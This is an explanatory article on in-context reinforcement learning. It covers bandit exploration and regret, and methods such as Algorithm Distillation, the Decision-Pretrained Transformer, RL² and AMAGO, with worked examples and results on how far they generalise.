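# In-context reinforcement learning: how frozen language models learn to act from past attempts and rewards in the prompt

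## What is in-context reinforcement learning?

In-context reinforcement learning happens when a model makes better choices as past attempts and their rewards accumulate in its input, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. For example, a language model might play a text game ten times, with the transcripts and scores of its earlier games in the prompt, and play the tenth game better than the first. A small network trained beforehand on thousands of mazes might likewise reach the exit of a new maze faster on its second visit. Part of the appeal is that the model can improve without the extra memory and computation needed to update its weights. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that choosing an action takes one forward pass through the network, while changing the weights usually also takes a backward pass, which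 requires a lot of memory and computation for large networks.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to act by trial and error. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes a state s (the situation it is in), takes an action a, and receives a numerical reward r. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of the observations and actions in an episode.

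The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Many formulations multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen, which slightly favors finishing sooner.

A reward measures how well the chosen action did, not how well another would have done. The simplest task where this matters is the bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a version where each option gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. An agent can learn how good an option is only by trying it, so it has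 to explore, which means choosing some actions for the information they bring, even if another looks better now. At some point it also has to stop exploring and use what it has learned to earn reward.

Regret measures how well an agent strikes that balance. It is the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best option. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, write it for T choices as

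regret = Σ (μ(best) − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the option chosen at step t, and μ(best) that of the best option.

### Changing the policy without changing the weights

In ordinary deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with weights θ, and learning means changing θ. The agent acts for a while, an algorithm works out which way to nudge the weights so that well-rewarded actions become likelier, and the agent goes on with the new weights. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set this beside the in-context case. In slightly simplified notation:

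- weight updates: π(a | s; θ′), with θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)
- in-context learning: π(a | s, C; θ), with θ unchanged

Here L is a loss computed from past trajectories, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the step size. C is the context, which is everything the model receives as input when it chooses an action, including the record of past attempts and the current state (the formula lists the state separately only for clarity). A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed during the task. Its policy can still change between attempts because C changes.

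Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write out how the context grows. Before episode t it is

Cₜ = (φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)),

where τ₁ is the trajectory of the first episode, r₁ its reward, and φ the rule that turns the pair into input. The rule may copy the attempt word for word or boil it down to a sentence of advice, and much of the difference between published methods comes down to φ.

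### Two buttons, four presses

The simplest prompt that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used describes a room with five coloured buttons, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. It asks the language model to collect as much reward as possible, lists the past presses, and asks for the next one. Cut down to two buttons, with four presses already made, the record might look like this:

- blue button, reward 1
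- green button, reward 0
- blue button, reward 0
- blue button, reward 0

The model reads the description of the room, these four lines, and the request for a choice. The prompt does not include the payout rates or what green would have paid the three times the model pressed blue.

Suppose that before the first press every payout rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, which is how Wang and colleagues generated one set of their two-button tasks. The estimated payout rate for each button should then be (wins + 1) / (presses + 2). This gives 2/5, or 0.40, for blue and 1/3, or about 0.33, for green. Blue has the higher estimate, but four presses are little evidence, and under the same assumption there is still a 40% chance that green is the better button.

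Blue is the right choice with one press left, but green is worth another try with a hundred left. Pressing green once more gives up about 0.07 of a reward on average, while knowing for certain which button is better would add about 9.5 rewards over those hundred presses, compared with pressing blue throughout. A rule that always picks the highest average so far will never try green again, because green's average is stuck at zero and blue's, which includes a win, will always be above zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues include this rule, which they call Greedy, as a baseline that does not explore and has a fixed chance of missing the best option forever.

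Suppose the model answers "green" and the reward is 1. The program that runs the experiment appends a fifth line, "green button, reward 1", and sends the whole text back for the next choice. Green's estimate is now 2/4, or 0.50, against 0.40 for blue, so a model that makes good use of the record should favour green. The model's weights have not changed. If the true rates are 0.4 for blue and 0.7 for green, the regret so far is 0.9, because each of the three blue presses had an expected loss of 0.3.

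Run and Ding require only that the network perform some computation with the same effect as that arithmetic, so that evidence in the context shifts which decision rule the model follows.

### Correct answers, expert records and rewards

Language models were already famous for a different kind of learning from the prompt. In few-shot learning, the prompt holds a handful of solved examples, pairs of an input and its correct answer, followed by a new input. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define in-context learning in these terms. (They reserve "few-shot learning" for an older practice that does adjust the weights on a few examples; in work on language models the phrase commonly covers the prompt-only kind, which is the sense here.)

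A few-shot prompt for the button task would list several rooms with the right button for each, so someone would have to know the answers in advance. The record of presses contains only the model's choices and their rewards, and a single reward doesn't settle which button is right. Blue could still be the better button after a press that earned 0. Because the record comes from the model's own choices, a model that explores badly has worse evidence to learn from, which can't happen with a fixed set of solved examples. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that learning without answers has a practical advantage, because expert demonstrations are hard to supply in quantity while a model is in use, but the environment can often score the model's own attempts.

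An expert who already knows that green gives more reward presses green every time, and a network trained on that trajectory learns to press green. Because the trajectory contains no mistakes or recoveries, it doesn't show the network how to find the better button in a new room. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, gave a similar explanation for the limits of two well-known systems that learn by imitating recorded play. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which plays many Atari games, needs weight updates to adapt to a new one. Gato, a single network for a wide range of tasks, needs an expert demonstration in its prompt. Neither improves through its own trial and error. Laskin and colleagues suspected the cause was the training data, which either came from policies that had finished learning or reached the network in pieces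 too short to show any progress.

Moeini and colleagues draw the same boundary in their survey. They omit many methods that learn to act from recorded trajectories because those methods do not improve as experience builds up in the context. They also cite a proof that, without strong assumptions, a network with only one trajectory in its context cannot outperform the policies that produced its training data.

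### In-context improvement and its causes

Those methods lack in-context improvement, which means performing better as relevant experience in the context grows. This has become the usual test for in-context reinforcement learning, partly because researchers can measure it without looking inside the network. A policy that is merely good from the start produces a flat performance curve, and Song and colleagues argue that because the weights are frozen, a rising curve can only come from the growing context. It is safer to plot the quality of the current attempt, as they do in their main results, because the best score so far tends to rise even if the model is guessing blindly.

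Knowing that the context causes the improvement leaves open which part of the context matters and how the network uses it. Moeini and colleagues describe one rival explanation for the early systems, task identification. A network trained only in rooms where one button gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% can identify the kind of room after a press or two, then repeat what worked in training. Its performance curve rises, but it may do badly in an unfamiliar kind of room.

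Another possibility is that past attempts help for reasons unrelated to their scores. In few-shot learning, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones lowered performance only marginally across 12 language models. The examples helped largely because they showed the range of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. A list of old attempts could help in the same way. Researchers disagree about the role of the reward in prompted language models. Song and colleagues found that performance dropped without it, which they count among their evidence for genuine reinforcement learning, while Kwon and colleagues found that improvement was almost unchanged after they flipped, randomised or deleted the reward.

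To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one part of the context and keep the rest the same. In the check that Run and Ding propose as decisive, the experimenter pairs the same observation with two different contexts and sees whether the model's choices shift in the direction each context implies and earn more as a result. Wang and colleagues ran a simple version in 2016. When they removed only the reward from their network's input, its performance fell to chance on every bandit task, so the network depended on the reward. Bandit tasks favour this result, because nothing else in the record could reveal which button is better. In programming, by contrast, a model can use an earlier attempt even without its score, because it can reuse the code.

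### Where the idea and the name come from

The idea predates its name, and Wang and colleagues trace it to 2001 work by Hochreiter and colleagues on recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Hochreiter's group trained such a network on a series of related prediction tasks and, at each step, fed it the correct answer to the previous one. After training, the network could improve on a new task with its weights held constant, though it still learned from correct answers rather than rewards.

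In November 2016 two groups replaced those answers with the network's own last action and the reward it had earned. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is named for its two layers of learning. A "slow" reinforcement learning algorithm tunes the weights over many tasks, and a "fast" learner, held in the network's memory, adapts to the current task. The memory persists across episodes of the same task, and training maximises the total reward over those episodes rather than the reward of any single one. In the paper's maze task, the layout and target stay the same between episodes, so the best strategy is to search efficiently the first time and go straight to the target afterwards.

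Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, arrived at nearly the same design. In one experiment, they trained a network on the two-button task in 20,000 rooms of 100 presses each, froze it, and tested it in new rooms. It had lower regret than two standard hand-designed methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which they treated as the optimal solution. The published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would have looked worse. Both groups regarded their work as meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to reinforcement learn. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies RL² as a "black box" method.

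Laskin and colleagues coined the term "in-context reinforcement learning" in October 2022. They borrowed a distinction from language-model research between in-weights learning, which updates parameters, and in-context learning, which does not. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict actions in the recorded learning histories of other agents. In the same month, in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) tested a language model without any extra training. They filled the prompts of Codex, a model for writing program code, with its own earlier trials on six toy tasks, and described the prompt as "the locus of learning". Of the five models they compared, only the largest learned consistently.

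This work has produced three kinds of system. The first is networks trained for the purpose, such as RL² and Algorithm Distillation, which are mostly small and learn from scratch on families of related tasks. The second is prompted language models, which nobody has trained specifically to learn from a record of rewards. Some receive past attempts and rewards unchanged, which this report calls raw-trajectory prompting and Kwon and colleagues call "direct" in-context reinforcement learning. Others first write summaries or reflections on what went wrong. The third is language models trained to explore. In LaMer, the framework in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), a language model plays several episodes in a row and writes a reflection between them. Training gives early episodes credit for rewards in later ones, so a first attempt that earns little reward can still count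 as good if it uncovers something useful.

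## How is a network trained to learn from rewards in its context?

Researchers train a network to use past rewards in its context in two main ways. In supervised pretraining, the network learns from records of past experience to predict the action that came next, or the action that would have been best. In reinforcement pretraining, the network itself acts in many tasks, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights so that it earns more reward.

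### Algorithm Distillation: imitating a learner

A reinforcement learning algorithm maps a history of observations, actions and rewards to a next action. Laskin and colleagues reasoned that a network could learn this mapping by imitation, as it could any other.

In Dark Room, their simplest navigation task, an agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find a hidden goal square. It observes its own coordinates and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal and 0 otherwise. The goal stays in the same place across episodes. On this task, Algorithm Distillation works as follows.

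1. Pick a goal at random and train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on it from scratch, with weight updates, until it has mastered the task.
2. Save everything the agent observed, did and earned along the way, in order, from the first aimless episodes to the last. This record is a learning history.
3. Do the same for many other goals. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories for each of their grid tasks and 4,000 for Watermaze, a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as pixels.
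4. Cut random stretches out of the histories, each long enough to cover several episodes, and train a transformer to predict every action in a stretch from what came before it.
5. Freeze the transformer and put it in a new task with an empty context. Append each observation, action and reward as it comes, and drop the oldest once the context is full.

The loss in step 4 is the usual one for predicting the next item in a sequence:

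L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where n runs over the histories and t over the steps, oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ₋₁ is the history before it. Rewards enter only as part of hₜ₋₁. Nothing in the loss asks for a high reward, so any improvement the transformer shows has to come from imitating agents that were improving.

The context has to span several episodes because the source agent's policy barely changes within one episode of 20 steps. A short window therefore looks like the record of a fixed policy, and the best prediction is that the agent will keep acting the same way. Over several episodes the policy improves, so to predict the next action well, the transformer has to infer how good the agent has been and how much it is about to improve. When Laskin and colleagues trained versions with different context sizes, in-context improvement first appeared with a context of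 roughly one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. A window of one episode helps a little because, at the start of a new episode, it still holds most of the previous one.

Training only on expert data fails for a related reason. Laskin and colleagues trained a comparison network the same way, but only on data from agents that had finished learning. This data contained no exploration to imitate, and the network failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks. The contrast was clearest when they filled the context with part of a held-out learning history, taken from anywhere between near-random and near-expert play. The expert-trained network roughly maintained the level of play it was shown, while the network trained on whole histories improved until it was close to optimal.

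The imitator can also learn faster than the agents it imitates. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, so consecutive episodes were separated by ten episodes' worth of learning. A transformer trained on these shortened histories improved in fewer episodes than the source algorithm had needed. The source agents still ended with slightly better performance, though each had its own weights for a single task.

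The method's main weakness is that its context must hold several episodes, and the computation in a standard transformer grows with the square of the context's length. That is manageable at 20 or 50 steps per episode, but Laskin and colleagues concede that most environments of interest have much longer episodes.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action

In Algorithm Distillation, the target is whatever the source agent did next, mistakes included. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with the best action. To make one training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), they draw a task at random, collect a set D of interactions with it, draw a state s in which the network must choose, and label that state with the optimal action a\*. The interactions can be poor, even random.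 The label is available because the experimenters built the task and know its answer. The network M with weights θ then minimises

E [ Σⱼ − log M_θ(a\* | s, Dⱼ) ],

where Dⱼ is the first j interactions in D, so the network practises with little evidence as well as with a lot. In the five-button bandits that Lee and colleagues used, D held up to 500 presses.

In a new task, D starts out empty. The network gives each action a probability, and the program draws one action at random from those probabilities and adds the result to D. The network explores without being trained to, because the training labels differ when D holds little evidence, so it learns to spread probability over several actions. If it has to work from a fixed set of old data instead, it takes the action it rates most probable.

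Suppose there are only two kinds of room, equally common. Button B pays out half the time in both. Button A pays with probability 0.6 in a rich room and 0.4 in a poor one, so the best button is A in a rich room and B in a poor one. Somebody has pressed A three times and received 1, 1 and 0. The likelihood of those results is

- in a rich room: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144
- in a poor room: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096

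The chance that the room is rich is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.096) = 0.6. Of the training examples with this record, 60% are labelled A and 40% are labelled B. If the network gives A a probability of p, its average loss on these examples is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). The loss is smallest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At p = 0.99, it would be 1.85. So the ideal network chooses A 60% of the time, which matches the probability that A is the best button.

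In general the loss is smallest when

M(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) π\*_τ(a | s),

where P(τ | D) is the probability of task τ given the interactions, and π\*_τ is the optimal policy for that task. Drawing an action from this mixture gives the same result as drawing a task from P(τ | D) and doing what would be best in it. That procedure is posterior sampling, and in bandits it goes by the name of Thompson sampling, one of the hand-designed methods that served as a yardstick for the 2016 networks.

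Posterior sampling has an advantage over the Greedy rule after bad luck. If A had failed twice in a row, the chance of a rich room would be 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31, and A's expected payout would be 0.46, less than B's 0.5. The Greedy rule would switch to B permanently, because pressing B reveals nothing about A. A posterior sampler would still press A 31% of the time, so it would keep getting evidence that could correct a wrong estimate. This exploration isn't always useful, however. After rewards of 1, 1 and 0 from A, A already has the higher expected payout, 0.52 against 0.5, and pressing B reveals nothing. The sampler still presses B 40% of the time, because it explores in proportion to its uncertainty and doesn't calculate how useful the information would be.

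Lee and colleagues prove that DPT matches posterior sampling under two main conditions. The network must fit its training distribution exactly, and whoever collected the interactions may base their choices on the record so far but not on hidden knowledge of the task. The calculation above used only the three rewards, not the fact that somebody had chosen A three times. That is correct if the person knew no more than the record shows. If an expert who knew the room had pressed the buttons, the choice of A would itself have been evidence that A was best. Under these conditions, random presses and presses chosen by Thompson sampling also lead to the same ideal network, provided that both can produce the same records.

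In tasks with several steps, a posterior sampler picks one guess about the task and follows it for a whole episode. The DPT used in the experiments makes a new guess at every step, so it could start towards one possible goal and then turn back towards another. For these tasks, the proof covers a modified version that also receives the earlier states and actions of the current episode, and Lee and colleagues describe the version they used as an approximation to it. Even in bandits, trained networks may not match posterior sampling. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* that their networks consistently failed statistical tests that any posterior sampler should pass.

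DPT can outperform the algorithm that collected its training interactions, because its labels don't come from that algorithm. In one experiment, the payouts of all the buttons depended on a few shared features, and the training contexts came from Thompson sampling, which treated each button separately. DPT still learned to use the shared features. It clearly beat Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, an algorithm that is given the features in advance.

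Producing the labels is also the most demanding part of the method. To test whether labels that weren't optimal would work, Lee and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 Dark Room tasks. They used the agents' stored experience as contexts and the trained policies' actions as labels. The resulting network did about as well as one trained with optimal labels, and better than Algorithm Distillation trained on the same data. This suggests that predicting the action a trained agent would take works better than predicting the learner's next step, at least when a trained agent is available for every training task.

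### RL²: carrying memory across episodes

Reinforcement pretraining doesn't need labels. In RL², Duan and colleagues divide training into trials of n episodes each, with a new task for each trial. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. It uses these inputs to update its hidden state, which is the recurrent network's memory, and to choose an action. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next and is reset when the trial ends.

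Training maximises the expected discounted reward over the whole trial,

max_θ E_τ [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], with t running through all n episodes of task τ.

Summing rewards over the trial makes exploration worth learning. In Duan and colleagues' maze task, reaching the target earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.04, so taking a route 25 steps shorter adds as much reward as reaching the target. A detour in the first episode that reveals such a route lowers that episode's reward but raises the total. If training counted each episode separately, it would discourage the detour. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the best balance of exploring and exploiting is only implicit in this objective, since it has no term for exploration. The objective still accounts for the value of information. In the two-room example, a network that maximised it perfectly would not waste presses on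 B after 1, 1 and 0.

Reinforcement learning does not always find a near-optimal strategy. With 50 buttons and 500 presses, RL² earned 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the near-optimal Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network by supervised learning on trajectories generated with the Gittins index, and the network matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. Imitation was easier to optimise, but it required a solution that someone had already worked out by hand.

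### AMAGO: making this work with transformers

RL² and its early successors used recurrent networks, which have to store information long before it is clear what will be useful. A transformer can instead look back at any step still in its context. These early methods also learned "on-policy", discarding experience after using it to update the weights. An off-policy algorithm keeps old experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly, but training transformers with long contexts this way tends to be unstable. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) introduced a set of changes that stabilize this training.

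Off-policy methods usually train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the future reward that each action will bring. Each commonly has its own sequence model, plus slowly updated copies, so a single update involves several passes through large networks. AMAGO instead uses one transformer to read the history, with a small actor and a small critic on top, and trains everything together with one combined loss. Earlier attempts to share the network in this way were unstable. Grigsby and colleagues say the key is to detach the critic from the actor's part of the loss. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and without this separation, training the actor could also raise the critic's ratings, regardless of how much reward the actions bring.

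Another problem comes from the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier step. If an agent learns that one step holds the answer, such as the moment it saw the key, training keeps raising that step's score until the attention becomes unstable. AMAGO adds normalisation to limit the scores, and replaces activation functions that can stop responding to new data.

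Grigsby and colleagues also lengthened the planning horizon. Nearly all earlier methods used a discount factor of 0.99 or less because higher ones made training unstable. At 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value, so an agent gains little by exploring for the sake of a later episode. At 0.999, the same reward counts for 61%. AMAGO learns values for many discount factors in parallel, so that at least one is likely to give the transformer a useful signal at any stage of training. It normally chooses actions using a discount factor of 0.999 or higher.

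AMAGO, which combines all the changes, stayed stable in all of its more than 120 runs on 39 environments from POPGym, a benchmark for memory. A version with the shared transformer but without the other changes collapsed in nine of those environments. In a separate memory test, AMAGO recalled a cue from 10,000 steps earlier, and the graphics card didn't have enough memory to test longer gaps.

When the task is to reach a stated goal, AMAGO can also turn stored failures into successful examples. If an agent sent to one place ends up at another, it can rewrite the instruction afterwards to match where the agent went. Without this relabelling, rewards in a 30 × 30 maze were too rare for the agent to learn from.

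Grigsby and colleagues also reproduced Algorithm Distillation on a version of Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. AMAGO adapted within the first few hundred steps, while Algorithm Distillation took several thousand more. They attribute the gap to the training objective. AMAGO is trained directly for reward over a chosen number of steps, whereas Algorithm Distillation imitates the learning in its training data, so its speed depends on how fast that learning was.

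### What each method needs

| Method | Context during training | Training target | What must be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Stretches of learning histories | The source agent's next action | A complete learning history for each training task, with short episodes |
| DPT | Any interactions with the task | The best action | An optimal or well-trained policy for each training task |
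| RL² | The network's own current trial | Reward over the trial | Live environments throughout training |
| AMAGO | The network's own stored experience | Reward over a long horizon | Live environments, though it reuses the data |

An advantage of the supervised methods is that the transformer doesn't interact with an environment during training. Researchers still have to run the source agents to collect data, and the 80,000 episodes in Lee and colleagues' PPO data covered only 80 small grid tasks. Recent datasets are far larger. *Vintix II* (2026) extends DPT to 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robotics, heating control and driving, with more than 700 million recorded steps.

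RL² and AMAGO need no teacher, but they need an environment in which an unskilled agent can fail millions of times. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion steps to get a strong baseline. Training for that long is rarely feasible outside a simulator, which is one reason much of the work of 2025 and 2026 has focused on relaxing the requirements of the supervised methods.

### Weaker data and better signals

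The most direct remedy for bad learning histories is to leave them out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, score each history on two counts:

- improvement = (average return + highest return − lowest return) / (2 × maximum possible return)
- stability = 1 − (average size of the drops between consecutive episodes) / (maximum possible return)

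The return here is the total reward of an episode. The method adds each history's improvement and stability scores, then draws histories with a probability that rises from 0 for the worst history of a task to 1 for the best, until the dataset is back to its original size. A history with returns of 0, 2, 6, 5 and 9 out of 10 has an improvement of 0.67 and a stability of 0.9, for a total of 1.57. A history with five returns of 9 has an improvement of 0.45 and a stability of 1, for a total of 1.45. The formula thus gives a higher score to a history that clearly improves than to one that is consistently good, which fits the failure of expert-only data.

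Filtering raised Algorithm Distillation's average return by 8.8% across four grid tasks. The gain grew to 27.8% when random behaviour made up 30% of the histories, but most of that came from a 91% jump in Dark Room. The other three tasks gained about 7% on average. Filtering can also only select from the histories already collected. Run and Ding call the distribution of histories the critical design variable, and point out that clean histories from tasks that never change may not teach a network to detect a change.

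Another approach, the Decision Importance Transformer from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), keeps all the data but imitates each recorded action in proportion to how well it turned out, so it needs no labels for the optimal actions. The recorded policies must still have earned reasonable rewards. According to the paper, it is highly unlikely that near-optimal actions could be inferred from random trajectories alone.

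In *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, Chen and Paternain (2024) built a training set from random behaviour. To label a state, their method tries each possible action, acts randomly for a fixed number of steps afterwards, and records which first action led to the highest return. If no action does well enough, it moves on to another state. The labels are right only if the best first action for an agent that then acts randomly is also the best for one that then acts perfectly. This holds in a grid with a single goal, because a step towards the goal helps both agents. It can fail with two rewards, depending on their sizes and the discount factor, because the random agent may do better to step towards a small reward nearby than towards a large one it would seldom reach.

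Chen and Paternain report an average advantage of 135% over the best competing method when the networks collect their own contexts. All the competitors also had to learn from random behaviour, which lacks the learning progress they are designed to distil. Chen and Paternain's method must be able to place the agent in a chosen state and try every action from there, which a log of random behaviour doesn't allow. Good labels can also require many trials. In the rich room above, where the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, their formula guarantees the right label with 95% probability after about 2,900 presses of each button, though this is a worst-case bound and far fewer would often be enough.

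A more general way past poor data is to learn values, as conventional reinforcement learning does. Suppose one recorded trajectory goes from the start to a corridor and then gets lost, while another begins in the corridor and reaches the goal. Neither is worth imitating from beginning to end, but the two together contain a good route. A value function can join them up. It estimates the worth Q(s, a) of an action as

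r + γV(s′),

the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the state it leads to. The second trajectory shows that the corridor is valuable, so the first trajectory's step into the corridor becomes valuable too.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, train a transformer to predict actions and to estimate Q and V from its context. V leans towards the value of the best actions in the data rather than the average. The transformer learns to imitate each recorded action with a weight of exp((Q − V)/λ), where the constant λ controls how strongly training favours better actions. Actions with Q above V therefore count for more than those with Q below it. A separate network, trained to predict each task's rewards and next states, replaces the long list of raw steps in the context with a short summary.

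*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) goes further and trains the transformer on the value estimates instead of by imitation. It reports gains over imitation when the data is random or suboptimal. Both methods are still limited by their data, because the estimated value of an action that rarely appears in the records is little more than a guess, and often too high. Rewards may also be missing, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trains networks from comparisons that show only which of two options was preferred.

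Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use value estimates for a different purpose, which is to make a network's performance steadier while it learns a new task. They noticed that after one unlucky episode in Dark Room, a network trained by Algorithm Distillation often played badly for several more. They attribute this to the network overreacting to bad luck, since a handful of returns is noisy evidence. So they train it to predict, alongside each action, how much reward to expect given everything in its context, and they write that prediction back into the context next to the actual reward. The network can then base later actions on a running estimate of how well it is doing as well as on the latest result.

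In Unlock, a grid task in which the agent must open a locked door, the share of episodes whose return was at least 5% lower than the previous episode's fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. By this measure, five of the six kinds of grid task became steadier and one became less steady. The gain depends on the network reading its own value estimates, since a version that learned to predict values but did not write them into the context did worse. The method needs more data than Algorithm Distillation. Besides the learning histories, it requires a measure of how good the source agent was at each stage of its training, which took another 400,000 evaluation steps for each kind of task.

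## How far do networks trained this way generalise to new tasks?

Networks trained by these methods usually adapt well to new tasks of a kind seen in training, such as a maze with the goal moved. They now sometimes succeed on new kinds of task. The evidence is weakest for the largest changes, to a new game or a different robot body, where the networks either needed expert demonstrations or produced what their designers called early results.

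### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A network that improves on a new task may be learning the task from its rewards, or it may only be recognising the training task that the new one most resembles. Moeini and colleagues suggest that the early networks may have done the second. In its ideal form, DPT works by recognising tasks, because the policies it mixes all belong to tasks in its training distribution.

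Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied the difference in image classification. Starting from a collection of handwritten digits, they generated up to about 16 million tasks by mixing the pixels and shuffling the labels in a different random way each time. In each task, a transformer with fixed weights saw labelled pictures one after another and had to label the next. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, describes how the network's behaviour changed with the number of training tasks:

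- With few tasks, it memorised them all, and its accuracy did not rise as it saw more examples.
- With more tasks, its accuracy rose as the examples accumulated, but only on tasks from training, which it had learned to recognise.
- With very many tasks, its accuracy also rose on new tasks, including some made from a different collection of pictures.

After 99 examples, a network trained only on altered digits could label pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy. Ordinary gradient descent reached 51%, an older recurrent design reached 28%, and guessing would give 10%. On small colour photographs, the network reached only 19%. Across designs, memory size predicted success better than parameter count.

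These examples came with correct labels, so the experiment can't show that the same change happens when a network learns from rewards. Still, it shows that improvement on familiar tasks is a poor guide to how a network will handle unfamiliar ones. The most informative tests are therefore tasks that a network would fail if it acted as it did in training.

### A new goal in a familiar place

Moving the goal is the smallest change to a task. Laskin and colleagues used RL²'s final score to estimate the best a network could achieve. On new tasks, Algorithm Distillation matched that score in the Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door grids and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. Algorithm Distillation also worked in a 17 × 17 version of Dark Room where the agent receives only a single reward, for finding the goal.

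Dark Key-to-Door has 81 possible squares for the key and 81 for the door, which makes 6,561 tasks. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them, and the network became near-optimal on tasks that were mostly new. However, 2,000 random tasks would include each key square and each door square about 25 times. The network had almost certainly trained on every key position and every door position, so only the pairings were new, and it could have handled those by recognising the two positions separately.

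In Watermaze the hidden platform can be anywhere in the maze, so no two tasks have exactly the same goal. But with 4,000 training histories, most test goals would have been close to one seen in training. The network still had to search for the platform and remember where it had found the reward, which a fixed policy can't do. These tests don't show whether it could adapt to a task unlike those in training.

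### Bandits with the rewards reversed

Laskin and colleagues also built a test in which patterns learned in training would mislead a network. Each bandit had ten buttons and allowed 100 presses. Odd-numbered buttons had the higher chance of reward 95% of the time in training, while even-numbered buttons had it 95% of the time in testing. A network that had only learned where rewards tend to be would start with the wrong buttons and might keep pressing them.

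The training histories came from UCB, which ranks each button by its average reward plus a bonus for buttons it has rarely pressed. Algorithm Distillation and RL² both learned reliably on the familiar pattern. When the pattern was reversed, Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² did worse. A network trained only on expert data did poorly in both cases.

The training objectives probably explain the difference. UCB doesn't use the buttons' numbers, so training a network to imitate it doesn't teach the network to favour odd ones. RL² trains a network to earn reward, and neglecting the even buttons was a good way to do that during training.

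Moeini and colleagues call this the first remarkable out-of-distribution result in the field. It counts against simple task recognition. But because the split was 95 to 5, bandits that favoured even buttons still appeared occasionally in training, and a network could have recognised them given enough evidence.

### New dynamics and new rules

Many control benchmarks use the physics simulator MuJoCo, with robots such as the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Researchers change the friction, the robot's mass or the speed that earns the most reward, and the network has to infer the change from experience. Often only one number is unknown, and a good network infers it almost at once. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) gave HalfCheetah a hidden target speed between 0 and 2. Their network did well from the first 100-step episode and stayed at about that level.

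In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) tested an agent that had to balance a pole on a cart without observing any velocities. Each new task mixed the agent's observations and controls in a new random way, so it had to work out what its inputs meant and what its actions did. Its performance rose over 16 attempts, and unlike an older recurrent network, it kept improving for longer than its training runs had lasted.

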